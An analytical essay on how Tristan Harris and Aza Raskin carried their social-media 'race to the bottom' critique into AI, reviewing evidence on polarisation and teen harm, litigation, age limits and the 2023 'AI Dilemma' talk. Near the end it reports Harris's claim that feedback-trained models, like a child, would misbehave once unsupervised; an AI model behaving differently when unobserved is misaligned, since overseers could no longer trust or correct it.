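# From the Race for Attention to the "Race to Recklessness": How Social-Media Critics Took Their Argument to AI

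## The Center for Humane Technology and the race for attention

The Center for Humane Technology is a San Francisco nonprofit that campaigns to change how technology companies design their products and make money. It became known for criticising social media. In March 2023 two of its founders, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, extended that criticism to artificial intelligence. They argued that competition was driving AI companies to release systems faster than they could make them safe, and they cited social media as the precedent. Most of the argument's structure came from one Harris had been making for ten years about websites, phones and the hours people spend on them.

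The older argument starts from the attention economy, a market in which companies earn money by capturing people's attention and selling it, mostly to advertisers. These companies have good reason to practise engagement optimisation, ranking or designing content so that people look, click, reply or stay longer. Harris claims that rivalry between them becomes a race to the bottom, in which each drops a standard because its rivals do, leaving all of them or the public worse off.

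### The founders and their organisation

Harris studied computer science at Stanford, where he took a class with B. J. Fogg, whose Persuasive Technology Lab taught students how software can change what people do. In 2007 he started Apture, a company that put explanatory pop-ups on news sites. *The Binge Breaker*, Bianca Bosker's 2016 profile of him in The Atlantic, describes him as torn at Apture between his belief in making facts easy to reach and publishers who wanted readers to stay longer and longer. Google bought Apture in 2011. Harris worked on an email app at Google, became its "design ethicist", and left in December 2015.

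Raskin is an interface designer and the son of Jef Raskin, who worked on Apple's Macintosh. He led user-experience work at Mozilla Labs, part of the organisation behind the Firefox browser, and founded several companies. In 2017 he started the Earth Species Project, which uses AI to try to decode animal communication, so he was already building with AI when he joined the later debate about it.

Harris, Raskin and Randima Fernando founded the Center in 2018. It grew out of Time Well Spent, a campaign Harris had introduced in 2014 for technology that serves people's own goals instead of maximising their screen time. By 2018 Harris had appeared on the television programme *60 Minutes*, and in January of that year Mark Zuckerberg borrowed the campaign's name when he said he wanted time on Facebook to be "time well spent". The campaign had become too large for one speaker, and the founders wanted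 a standing organisation that could educate the public, advise legislators and train designers. In 2020 all three appeared in the Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma*, which brought the Center its largest audience up to then.

The Center is a public charity under US tax law and asks for donations. In 2024 it took in $3.6 million, spent $6.3 million, and had 17 staff and five volunteers.

### From an arms race to the brain stem

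The first text behind the race argument was *A Call to Minimize Distraction and Respect Users' Attention*, a 141-slide presentation that Harris wrote for colleagues at Google. He sent it to a few of them in February 2013, and it eventually reached tens of thousands of employees. Most of it concerns psychology. Harris lists five weaknesses that product designers can exploit. For example, people are bad at predicting how much time a click will take, and they are drawn to unpredictable rewards, the principle behind slot machines.

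Near the end of the transcript that psychologist Paul Marsden published as *Google's Vision doc for digital wellbeing*, Harris explains that successful products compete by exploiting these weaknesses, so their makers cannot stop without giving up growth. He calls this an "arms race" and a "tragedy of the commons", in which everyone ruins a shared resource because each person gains by taking a little more. Here the shared resource is people's silence and ability to think.

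In 2013 he argued that start-ups were too small to change anything but that Google could, because it set the notification standards on more than half the world's mobile phones. Google also made its money from searches, so it gained when people found what they needed and got on with their lives. He thought a dominant company with such unusual incentives could leave the race for attention and change those standards.

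The famous phrase "race to the bottom of the brain stem" does not appear in that presentation. It took shape over the next three years. By June 2015 a short biography of Harris, printed with his article *Is Technology Amplifying Human Potential or Amusing Ourselves to Death*, referred to "a race to the bottom for seducing people's attention". In October 2015 the announcement of his talk *An ethical attention economy* described a race to seduce people's "psychological instincts". *The Binge Breaker*, in The Atlantic's November 2016 issue, credited him with the full phrase, which he probably settled on some time in the preceding year. He used it on American television on 30 January 2017, telling PBS News Hour "I call it the race to the bottom of the brain stem". The brain stem controls breathing and basic arousal, and in the metaphor it stands for impulse. Companies appeal to ever more basic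 impulses because their rivals already exploit the less basic ones.

### Why the argument blames competition

The phrase spread most widely through Harris's April 2017 TED talk, *How a handful of tech companies control billions of minds every day*. He explained the race using autoplay, a feature most viewers had on their own screens. YouTube wants more of people's time, so it autoplays the next video. Netflix loses some of its share of the evening, so it autoplays the next episode. Facebook then loses share to both, so it autoplays the videos in its newsfeed. Each company responds reasonably to its competitors, and people can end up sleeping less without anyone deciding that they should.

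Harris has consistently said that bad intentions are not the problem. He told PBS that nobody on the Gmail team ever asked how to addict people to email. He did hear people ask whether the phone should buzz for each new message, and the answer interrupted a billion people at dinner. When the head of TED, Chris Anderson, remarked after the talk that the people he knew in these companies had "no shortage of good intent", Harris agreed and blamed the race, according to the transcript on Amara, a subtitling site. In a talk at Stanford the same year, *An Arms Race for Your Attention*, he advised listeners to ignore a company's mission statement and look at what it is beholden to.

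To illustrate this logic, the table below lists invented earnings for two platforms that each choose between restraint and exploitation.

| | Platform B restrains itself | Platform B exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Platform A restrains itself | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 5, B earns 14 |
| Platform A exploits | A earns 14, B earns 5 | A earns 7, B earns 7 |

If B restrains itself, A earns 10 by doing the same and 14 by exploiting. If B exploits, A earns 5 by restraining itself and 7 by exploiting. A therefore earns more by exploiting whatever B does. B faces the same figures, so both exploit and earn 7, when both could have earned 10. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It doesn't require greed, because a manager at A who worries only about being left with 5 will make the same choice as one who wants the 14.

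The table leaves out users. Exploitation might take an hour of their sleep each night or none, and all eight figures would stay the same. This is how Harris says good people can produce a bad result, and why he puts little faith in appeals to conscience. A fine would work better. If a regulator charged 5 for exploiting, the 14 would fall to 9 and the 7 to 2, and restraint would be more profitable whatever the rival did.

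Two of the table's assumptions are questionable. One is that the platforms choose only once. Real companies compete year after year, and each could hold back for as long as the other does. A company that broke such a truce would gain 4 in the first year and lose 3 in every year after, so it would end up worse off if it values next year's earnings at more than four-sevenths of this year's. Such truces are harder to keep when there are many rivals and new ones keep arriving, but they are still possible.

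The other assumption is that the platforms lose when both exploit. That holds if the supply of attention is fixed and they are only competing for shares of it. But Harris has also suggested that companies can enlarge the supply by getting people to follow three or four things at once. If the last cell held 12 instead of 7, exploitation would still be the better choice for each platform, but neither would have a reason to want a truce. The whole loss would fall on users, and any rule would have to come from outside the industry, over its objections.

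It is also unclear whether competition is the cause. In the PBS interview, Harris said there would be a problem as long as technology companies' business model was advertising. Even a platform with no rivals would earn more from more screen time if it were paid by the minute. Advertising gives companies a reason to increase screen time, and rivalry makes it hard for any of them to stop. Harris does not usually separate the two, which matters little for Facebook and YouTube. The distinction matters more when the argument is applied to other industries, because companies can be rivals without relying on advertising.

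The usual objection was that people like these products and can leave them. Erin Griffith raised it in *Why Does the Consumer Internet Prey on Our Time?* (2016), a Fortune column on an essay by Harris, but thought it weak because it is impractical to give up a messaging service that all one's friends use. Anderson raised a version of it at TED, asking what was wrong with the world being more interesting than ever. Harris replied that even a perfect sequence of videos would only keep a person hooked for longer, and that the system had no notion of a boundary such as bedtime. His reply is fair as far as sleep goes, but it doesn't explain how an outsider would tell a well-spent hour from a wasted one.

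### "Human downgrading" and the Senate

On 23 April 2019 Harris and Raskin presented an expanded version of the argument at the SFJAZZ Center in San Francisco. Axios' *Former Googler outlines how Big Tech can stop "downgrading humanity"* (2019) reported an audience of 300, including academics, longtime critics and a few people from Apple, Google and Twitter. Harris and Raskin introduced the term "human downgrading", which the Center uses for a group of harms (shorter attention spans, weaker relationships, less civility, less agreement about facts) that it treats as one system with one cause.

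In the transcript, *Humane*, Harris argues that people watching for the day when machines overtake human strengths missed an earlier point, when machines learned to exploit human weaknesses. His main example is YouTube. By his figures, 20 per cent of Google's search results about a flat earth favoured the idea, compared with 35 per cent of YouTube's search results and 90 per cent of its recommendations. He adds that nobody wanted this to happen. The system was built to lengthen viewing, and it recommended such videos because they did so.

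Harris told Axios after the event that the first company to reform alone "will just get killed" by rivals without its ethics, which is the low-payoff corner of the table above. His own talk contains some evidence against this. He acknowledged that YouTube had by then turned down its recommendations of flat-earth, anorexia and anti-vaccine videos, and YouTube survived, though he said it had fixed only the cases that journalists had reported in English. VOA News' *Technology Ethics Campaigners Offer Plan to Fight 'Human Downgrading'* also credited the two founders with prompting Apple and Google to nudge phone owners towards less screen time. These examples contradict the strict version of the race, in which no company can move first. They fit a looser version, in which companies make small changes under public pressure when they have little to lose.

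Two months later, on 25 June 2019, he took the argument to a subcommittee of the Senate Commerce Committee. He used the phrase in his spoken testimony, printed in the committee's record, *Optimizing for Engagement* (2024), and described the race as a series of steps. In his account, companies begin with design tricks, such as an endless feed that refreshes like a slot machine. When those stop being enough, they add likes and follower counts so that people crave attention from each other. Then they compete to build the software that best predicts what will keep a given person watching. Senators were already raising similar concerns. John Thune, the Republican chairman, wanted material for a bill that would let people use platforms without algorithms driven by their personal data, and Brian Schatz, the senior Democrat, said that companies had made engagement their highest priority.

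By this time Harris had given up on his 2013 approach of trying to change Google from the inside. In his written statement to the committee, he said he had failed "because companies don't have the right incentive to change", and that only pressure from policymakers, shareholders, the media and advertisers had ever worked. He asked for fiduciary law, which obliges a lawyer, for example, to act in a client's interest, to apply to platforms, arguing that they know more about their users than any lawyer or priest does.

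He handled evidence less carefully than he analysed incentives. The written statement gives a 170 per cent rise in depressive symptoms among girls aged 13 to 18, but in the hearing he applied the same figure to girls aged 10 to 14 and named social media as the cause. The race argument does not depend on that number, though much of its persuasive effect on audiences did.

### The turn to AI

Artificial intelligence had a limited role in these texts from early on. *The End Game of AI*, another part of the 2017 Stanford talk, describes it as the latest weapon in the fight for attention, software that improves with every click until it can anticipate what people think. Harris ended the TED talk by suggesting that people deal with the runaway AI that already existed, the newsfeed, instead of worrying about hypothetical ones that might escape human control and maximise a single goal.

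The Center dates its turn to AI to 2023. Its page on *The AI Dilemma*, a talk Harris and Raskin gave that March, says that AI industry insiders came to the Center with concerns "in the spring of 2023", as generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) was spreading quickly. But the page dates the talk to 9 March, so the insiders must have come earlier. The "early 2023" in Nate Hagens's *Ending the AI Arms Race*, the notes to a podcast episode with Harris, fits better. Neither account names the insiders or their companies, and both come from the Center's side.

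According to Hagens, people inside the labs warned Harris that a dangerous jump in the systems' capabilities was coming. The Center says it recognised "familiar patterns" in what it heard, including competitive pressure. It already had an explanation for those patterns.

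## The Social Dilemma and the evidence on social media's harms

In March 2023 Harris and Raskin summed up the history of social media as "humanity lost" and based their warning about AI on that claim. The documentary *The Social Dilemma* makes the fullest popular case for it.

### What the film claimed and who saw it

Jeff Orlowski, the director, had made films about glaciers and coral reefs before he began working with Harris and the Center in 2018. Netflix released the film on 9 September 2020. For much of its 94 minutes, former employees of Facebook, Google and Twitter explain what they built and why it worries them. Between the interviews, actors play a family whose teenage son, Ben, slides into an extremist movement and whose daughter, Isla, becomes depressed after people online criticise her looks. One actor plays three versions of an algorithm, responsible for engagement, growth and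 advertising, who sit in a control room working out which notification will bring Ben back to his phone.

Harris compares the phone to a slot machine, as he had in 2013. Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, presents figures for American girls. Among those aged 10 to 14, hospital admissions for self-harm had risen 189 per cent since 2009, and suicide was 151 per cent above its 2001–2010 average. Among girls aged 15 to 19, the increases were 62 per cent for self-harm and 70 per cent for suicide. Some of these percentages are large because the starting rates were low. The suicide rate in the younger group, for example, rose from under one in 100,000 a year to roughly two. On politics, Orlowski told WBUR (2020) that his greatest worry was the loss of a shared sense of reality, since each person now sees their own facts.

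The film attributes all this mostly to the business model. In an interview for Goldman Sachs, Harris said its "real message" was that users are the product, and that they are worth more when they are addicted, distracted and polarised. The film puts less emphasis on rivalry between companies, which he had made central to his TED talk.

Netflix reported that 38 million households watched *The Social Dilemma* in its first 28 days, second only to *American Murder* among its documentaries at the time, according to The Independent's *American Murder, Enola Holmes, and more*. Netflix then counted a household after two minutes of viewing, according to FlixPatrol's *What are the most-watched Netflix movies and TV shows*. The Center for Humane Technology's *Awareness in Action* gives a larger figure, more than 100 million viewers in 190 countries by 2025, but does not explain how they were counted.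 Netflix sells subscriptions in about 190 countries, so 190 may only be the number of countries where the film was available.

### Polarisation and democracy

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), by Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Matthew Gentzkow, reports the first large experiment on whether Facebook divides people. The researchers recruited 2,743 American users before the 2018 midterm elections and asked how much money each would want for leaving Facebook for four weeks. From the 61 per cent who would accept less than $102, they chose at random whom to pay. The people who left had about an hour more free time a day and knew less about the news. Their score on an index of political polarisation fell by 0.16 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle to about 44th place among 100 people ranked from least to most polarised. They disagreed less about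 policy, but the experiment did not show that they disliked the other party any less.

Before the 2020 election Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics on a larger set of experiments. Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for three months, in samples of more than 20,000 people on each platform. People spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, and on Facebook they saw less abuse, but their polarisation did not measurably change. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut the share of posts from like-minded sources by about a third for some of 23,377 Facebook users, and this also had no measurable effect on their attitudes. Allcott and a larger team then paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the vote. Their results, published in 2024, showed effects on polarisation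 close to zero, and the samples (19,857 and 15,585 people) were big enough to rule out more than a small change.

These results are weaker evidence for the platforms' innocence than Meta's supporters suggested. Meta paid the studies' costs and controlled the data. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in *Science* in 2024 that the company had also introduced emergency measures around the election that reduced untrustworthy news in its ordinary feed, so the academics were comparing the chronological feed with an algorithmic feed that had less untrustworthy news than usual. Each experiment also changed the feeds of only a few thousand people. If social media polarises a country by changing how politicians campaign and what newspapers print, people who leave Facebook for six weeks are still exposed to those changes.

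In a newer study that did not need X's permission, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) built a browser extension that used a language model to find posts expressing hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules. The extension moved these posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 people during the 2024 presidential campaign. After ten days, feelings towards the other party were about two points warmer on a 100-point scale among people who saw less of this content, and about two points colder among those who saw more. The researchers estimated that this shift equals about three years of change in the American average. It is not known how long the effect lasts.

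In 2023, Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) ran a seven-week experiment with X's own algorithm on nearly 5,000 American users. People whom they switched from the chronological to the ranked feed used X more and became more conservative on several questions. For example, they were about five percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasised. Switching people the other way changed little, apparently because they kept following activist accounts they had found through the algorithm. This may explain why Meta's users hardly changed when the academics turned their algorithm off. Neither switch affected how much people disliked the other party.

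Smitha Milli and colleagues audited Twitter's existing ranking algorithm in early 2023 with about 800 users. They found that it promoted angry posts attacking political opponents, that this left readers feeling worse about those opponents, and that people did not prefer the political posts it picked. The mechanism in the film is therefore real on at least one platform, but it is much harder to show that it explains divisions in the United States. Levi Boxell, Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found in 2017 that polarisation had grown most among older Americans, who used the internet and social media least. They later compared twelve rich democracies and found that dislike between parties had risen sharply in the United States but fallen in several others, although all of them had Facebook.

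### Compulsive use

Allcott, Gentzkow and Lena Song tested the slot-machine claim in *Digital Addiction* (2022), an experiment with about 2,000 American adults who had Android phones. They paid some participants to cut their use for three weeks and gave others an app that let them limit their own use. The paid participants kept using social media less after the payments stopped, as one would expect of a habit. Many who had the app chose to limit their future use, which suggests that they did not trust themselves. The economists estimated from these responses that self-control problems account for 31 per cent of the time people spend on social media.

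That is a lot of unwanted time, and it supports a good part of what Harris had been saying since 2013. But by the same estimate, people with full self-control would still choose about two-thirds of their current use, which the film barely covers.

### Teenagers

Haidt expanded his case in *The Anxious Generation* (2024), arguing that smartphones and social media replaced play and sleep in the early 2010s and caused the rise in depression and anxiety among teenagers, especially girls. Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, reviewed the book in *Nature* and wrote that the evidence did not support it. She argued that large studies find small associations or none, and that any association may arise because young people who are already unwell go online more.

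Part of the dispute is over the size of the association. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski's 2019 analysis of surveys of 355,358 adolescents found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 per cent of the differences in their well-being. Haidt replies that such figures combine boys with girls and television with Instagram. He gives correlations of 0.15 to 0.20 for girls and social media alone, which would explain 2 to 4 per cent. Those shares are still small, though they can matter when almost every teenager is exposed. Correlations alone cannot show whether social media use or unhappiness came first.

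Experiments can test whether social media causes harm, but few have involved adolescents. Christopher Ferguson of Stetson University pooled 27 experiments in 2024 and found an average effect of 0.09 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch objected that he had mixed trials lasting a day or a week, in which people may be suffering from withdrawal, with longer ones, most of which showed improvement. Allcott's team reported a much bigger test in 2025, using people who had left Facebook or Instagram before the 2020 election. Emotional state improved by 0.06 standard deviations among those who left Facebook and 0.04 among those who left Instagram. The Instagram effect came mainly from women under 25, which fits Haidt's account, although everyone in the sample was an adult.

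Haidt also says that experiments on individuals test the wrong thing, because a girl who quits alone loses her friends' company while they stay online. Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) avoided this problem by studying Facebook's staggered rollout to American colleges between 2004 and 2006, which gave whole campuses access at once. Students' mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations, apparently mostly because they compared themselves with others. This is probably the best evidence that social media itself did harm, but it gives little support to the film's case against ranked feeds, since Facebook had none for almost all of that period.

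Adriana Corredor-Waldron and Janet Currie found in New Jersey records that much of the apparent rise in suicide-related hospital visits followed new guidance on screening girls for depression and a change in how hospitals code injuries. Those changes do not explain the rise in suicides. A committee of the US National Academies concluded in December 2023 that research had not shown that social media affects adolescent health across the population, but accepted that it can harm some young people.

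The rise in teenage distress that started the argument has since reversed. *The Kids Are All Right Online*, an opinion piece against Haidt in Thinkable Review, reports that suicide, self-injury and reported depression have fallen among American teenagers in recent years, and that distress among young Australians has dropped sharply since 2022. Social media use stayed high throughout. This weakens any argument that relies on use and distress rising together, but neither the earlier rise in distress nor the recent fall can establish whether social media causes harm.

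### Verdicts and settlements

American courts have been considering the narrower question of whether particular companies harmed particular people. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the case of K.G.M., a 20-year-old Californian who said that features such as autoplay had contributed to her depression and body dysmorphia. Duffy (2026) reports in *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial* that the jurors decided both companies knew their design was dangerous, failed to warn of it and caused her substantial harm. They assigned 70 per cent of the responsibility to Meta. The award, including punitive damages, was $6 million.

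A judge later refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*, and both companies have appealed. Meta argues that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *How the landmark verdict against Meta and YouTube could hit their businesses* (2026). The jurors can be right about K.G.M. even if Odgers is right about the average teenager, because a civil jury decides what is more likely than not for one plaintiff.

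No other jury has yet reached a verdict in the cases young people have brought over addiction, and thousands of cases remain. The second Los Angeles trial was to test the claims of two teenagers, but TikTok, YouTube and Meta settled with both, and Snap did the same after jury selection had begun. Novak Jones (2026) reported in *Snap settles with two teens during trial* that the next test trials should start in March 2027.

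The largest sum came from the states' federal case against Meta in Oakland. The trial ended in August, before Mark Zuckerberg could testify, when Meta agreed to pay and to change how Facebook and Instagram work for teenagers. *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B* (Clausen and Fernandez, 2026) reports claims by 47 states, while Novak Jones reports a settlement of up to $18 billion with nearly every state and territory. The Center for Humane Technology says that the attorneys general who sued in 2023 cited *The Social Dilemma* as a catalyst, but this is the Center's own account. Some other large sums concern different conduct. For example, a New Mexico judge's $25 billion penalty against Meta in October followed a finding that it had misled users about privacy and hate speech, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial*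 (2026).

### Age limits

Australia's law has barred under-16s from holding accounts on the main platforms since 10 December 2025. So far it has reduced account-holding more than use. In a government survey, the share of 10- to 15-year-olds with an account fell from 52.4 to 42.1 per cent, but the share using social media fell only from 85.9 to 81.5 per cent, according to the Korean journalists 정 and 신 in *12세 소녀 죽음 부른 SNS 막으면 끝?*. Luke Wolfenden of the University of Newcastle, who followed 408 adolescents for the law's first three months, told them that only 66 per cent had encountered any age check, and that the most common kind asked users to type in their age. Louise Holly of the University of Geneva told Internazionale's *I divieti contro i social media funzionano?* (2026) that three months was too short to expect a change of habits. Australia's experience also cannot yet show whether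 teenagers are better off with less social media, because their use has fallen so little.

Other governments have not waited to find out. VietnamPlus' *Nhiều nước đặt giới hạn tuổi sử dụng mạng xã hội* reports that more than 20 countries have adopted age limits or are studying them, including Indonesia and Malaysia, which already restrict under-16s. Turkey has barred platforms from registering under-15s since 1 November, and Greece will ban the same age group from 1 January 2027, LB.ua's *Італія планує обмежити доступ підлітків до соцмереж* (2026) reported. Britain plans a limit of 16, and Italy's parliament will probably approve a limit, with parental accounts for 13- to 15-year-olds, by the end of December. But France's Constitutional Council struck down a ban for under-15s in August because it restricted children's basic rights too much, and Reddit and a civil-liberties group are challenging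 Australia's law in its High Court.

Some lawmakers have moved from age limits toward rules on design, which is closer to what Harris asked for. The European Commission's proposal of 17 September would bar under-13s, limit infinite scroll (which Raskin invented) and stop notifications during sleeping hours, according to NTV's *Avrupa, sosyal medyada çocuklara kalkan oluşturuyor. İşte ülke ülke alınan önlemler* (2026). The EU's member states and parliament have yet to agree to it. Australia's lower house has passed a bill imposing similar duties on platforms.

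### Competition or the business model

For Harris's later argument about AI, it matters whether competition, and not just advertising, caused the harm.

That platforms compete for the same hours is fairly clear. In November 2025 a federal judge, James Boasberg, rejected the US government's claim that Meta held a monopoly, partly because people moved to Facebook and Instagram when TikTok went dark. Meta watched its rivals closely too. Lawyers for K.G.M. showed the jury an internal document which found that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to return to Instagram as to competing apps, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026). (The headline is wrong, since civil juries do not find guilt.)

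None of the experiments above tested whether competition between companies makes the products worse. They changed a person's feed or took away the app. Facebook's spread through the colleges and its role in Myanmar, which the film uses as an example of online hatred turning into violence, suggest that harm does not need much competition. United Nations investigators reported in 2018 that Facebook had been useful to people spreading hatred in Myanmar, and that for most users there Facebook was the internet. It therefore had hardly any competition in the country.

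Facebook's experience after 2018 is the best evidence for Harris's argument. In January 2018 the company said it had changed its feed in ways that cut use by 50 million hours a day, a figure it repeated in its reply to the film. TikTok then grew quickly, and in 2020 Facebook copied it by adding Reels, a feed of short videos, to Instagram. But Facebook's own researchers warned that the 2018 change rewarded outrage, as the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021, so fewer hours did not mean a healthier feed.

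Under the August settlement, Meta owes $5 billion of the total only if the states reach similar deals with Snap, TikTok and YouTube. This condition may be another hint that companies fear being the only one to reform, though Meta may simply have wanted to pay less.

The evidence for "humanity lost" is therefore strongest on habit, and reasonably strong on ranking that rewards hostility and on harm to some young people. Researchers still dispute whether social media explains the teenage mental-health crisis or America's political divisions. Harris and Raskin carried over to AI their claim that the race between companies was to blame. That claim is plausible, but researchers have hardly tested it.

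## The AI Dilemma talk of March 2023

Harris and Raskin first presented their warning about AI as a slide show for people with influence. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Harris recalled that they had interviewed "the top 100 people in AI" in January 2023 and built the presentation from what they heard. They gave it in New York, Washington and San Francisco. The best-known version is from 9 March, when they spoke in San Francisco to what the Center for Humane Technology's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) calls a private gathering of technologists and decision-makers. OpenAI had released its chatbot ChatGPT three months earlier, and it released a more capable model, GPT-4, five days after the talk.

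According to the transcript, Harris and Raskin began by granting that AI does a lot of good. Raskin had just used ChatGPT to make himself a Spanish tutor in 15 minutes. They objected to how companies were releasing AI. Harris said he felt as if Robert Oppenheimer had called him in 1944 to tell him that a world-changing technology was coming and that its makers were handling it dangerously. He then cited a survey in which, he said, half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance that humans would go extinct because they could not control AI.

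### The three rules

Raskin set out three rules of technology: inventing a technology creates new responsibilities; if the technology confers power, it starts a race; and if nobody coordinates the race, it ends in tragedy.

To illustrate the first rule, he said that people did not need a legal right to privacy until cheap cameras came onto the market, when Louis Brandeis, later a Supreme Court justice, had to invent one. The Center for Humane Technology's YouTube recording includes a second example, that nobody needed a right to be forgotten until computers could remember everything. That right lets people have private information removed from search results in some circumstances. Few people would dispute this rule, since laws often lag behind inventions.

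The other two rules restate the argument about competition that Harris had been making since 2013. Raskin said that no single player can stop the race and that this was what *The Social Dilemma* "was about", although the film had blamed advertising more than competition. His evidence for the third rule also came mostly from social media, which is a single case, and researchers still dispute how large the tragedy was.

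Harris used nuclear weapons as the hopeful example. Only nine countries have them, and governments agreed to stop testing them above ground. He thought AI would be far harder to contain, because it needs no uranium and is "more decentralized", like calculus.

### First and second contact

Harris called social media humanity's first contact with AI and generative AI the second. He counted social media as AI because the software that picks the next video is a simple AI aimed at the viewer's brain. Raskin suggested remembering the difference as "curation" and "creation." Harris presented the damage from the first contact, including addiction, shortened attention spans and the breakdown of democracy, as established fact.

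They then described both contacts in the same way. Companies tell a friendly story, critics raise particular complaints, and something more powerful operates underneath.

| | First contact: curation | Second contact: creation |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI does | Chooses which posts and videos people see | Produces text, images, speech and code |
| The friendly story | Everyone gets a voice, friends connect, small businesses find customers | People work faster, scientists solve hard problems, the economy grows |
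| The usual complaints | Addiction, disinformation, mental health, censorship | Bias, lost jobs, secrecy, a chatbot behaving creepily towards a journalist |
| What lies underneath | Software that maximises engagement | Abilities that keep growing and spread into every institution |

Much of this came straight from the older argument, including the claims that nobody intends the harm and that fixing the complaints one at a time is "whack-a-mole" because the race produces new ones. But the last row of the table does not match as well as the others. Newsfeeds were optimized for time spent, whereas Harris conceded that the new systems were "not even optimizing for anything particularly". The harms he expected from them, such as automated hacking, blackmail and scams, come mostly from people misusing a general ability. Competition can explain why a company releases that ability too early, but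 not why people misuse it.

The talk fully returned to the older argument about the race for attention only when Harris predicted that chatbot makers would compete for "an intimate spot in your life". Raskin called this the race to intimacy.

Harris and Raskin urged quick action, before AI became entangled with society. Harris said that social media had taken children's identity, journalism, elections and national security hostage, and that this had made it hard to regulate. By his figures, Facebook took four and a half years to reach 100 million users and Instagram two and a half, but ChatGPT took two months. A week before the talk, Microsoft had begun putting its Bing chatbot in the Windows 11 taskbar, and Snapchat had added a chatbot for its young users.

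David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in 1980 that a technology is easiest to control when people know least about its effects, and that by the time they know more, it is expensive to change. Harris's answer to this problem was to presume that a system is unsafe until its makers show otherwise, as with drugs and aircraft. Social media suggests that entanglement makes regulation late and expensive, but not impossible. American states forced Meta to change its products for teenagers about 20 years after Facebook began.

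### Abilities nobody planned

The next part of the talk had no counterpart in the social-media argument. Raskin explained that vision, speech and language were separate fields until 2017, when researchers invented the transformer, a type of model that learns by predicting the missing or next piece of a sequence. Text, images, sounds, brain scans and strands of DNA can all be treated as sequences, so progress in one field now helps all of them. Raskin and Harris named the resulting systems "Gollems", after the clay figure of Jewish folklore that comes to life.

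Some demonstrations needed more explanation. For example, Raskin showed software that reconstructed a person's inner monologue from a brain scan and said that no law yet protected what people think. This matches work by Jerry Tang and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin, who needed about 16 hours of scans from each participant and found that people could defeat the decoder by thinking about something else.

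Raskin put most weight on emergent abilities, which appear unplanned as a model gets bigger. He showed models that kept failing at arithmetic as they grew and then suddenly succeeded. Harris quoted Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI work, as writing that there were few compelling explanations for this. Seven weeks later Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford argued that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose the answer to a sum has five digits and a model gets credit only if all five are right. A model that gets each digit right half the time will get 3 per cent of the sums right. At 80 per cent per digit it will get 33 per cent, and at 95 per cent it will get 77 per cent. The score seems to leap even though the underlying skill improves steadily. The abilities are still real, but this makes some of them less mysterious than Raskin suggested.

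His most striking example was theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else knows or believes. He said that OpenAI's models had none in 2018, had reached the level of a four-year-old in 2020, and by November 2022 were almost at the level of a nine-year-old. The claim came from a paper that Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, had posted the month before. Kosinski gave the models stories used to test children. In one, a bag full of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", and Sam, who cannot see inside, reads the label. The correct answer is that Sam believes the bag contains chocolate, and GPT-3.5 gave that answer a probability of 99 per cent.

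The main objection was available before the talk. In February, *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) reported tests of GPT-3.5 on slightly altered versions of the same stories. When the bag was transparent, GPT-3.5 still gave a 95 per cent probability that Sam believed it held chocolate. The probability was 98 per cent when Sam could not read, and 87 per cent when she had filled the bag and written the label herself. Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than a high average score. If a machine gets a hundred small multiplications right but fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably not learned to multiply.

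Kosinski's own final version, published in 2024, supports him on that model. It used 40 new stories and counted one as solved only if a model answered all eight variants correctly. The November 2022 version of GPT-3.5, which Raskin had placed near age nine, solved 20 per cent. GPT-4 solved 75 per cent, which *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) compares to six-year-olds' performance.

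Later results were better still. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), another group found in 2024 that GPT-4 matched people on false beliefs and beat them on irony and other non-literal language. Kosinski thought that anyone who accepts these tests for children must accept them for models. Ullman disagreed, because it is reasonable to consider how a machine arrives at its answers as well as whether they are right. Raskin was right that the models were improving but overstated how far they had come. He also kept calling the ability "strategy", but working out where a boy will look for his cat is very different from planning how to manipulate him.

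Harris returned to the nine-year-old when he discussed safety. The best method then available was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to give the kind they prefer. Harris compared this to clicker-training a dog and said a nine-year-old trained that way would misbehave once the adult left the room. He said of AI models, "There's no research on how to make them align in a longer-term sense."

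That was false, because the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley had worked on the problem for well over a decade. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then all at OpenAI, proposed having two AI systems debate each other so that a person could judge answers too hard to check directly. In November 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic published an experiment on supervising models that know more than their supervisors.

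Harris contradicted himself later in the talk, when he said that people building AI outnumbered those working on safety by 30 to one. Two weeks later, the Center for Humane Technology worded its summary more carefully, saying that safety researchers are "in short supply". Harris could fairly have said that nobody had a method known to work. OpenAI acknowledged this in July 2023, when it set up a team to find one.

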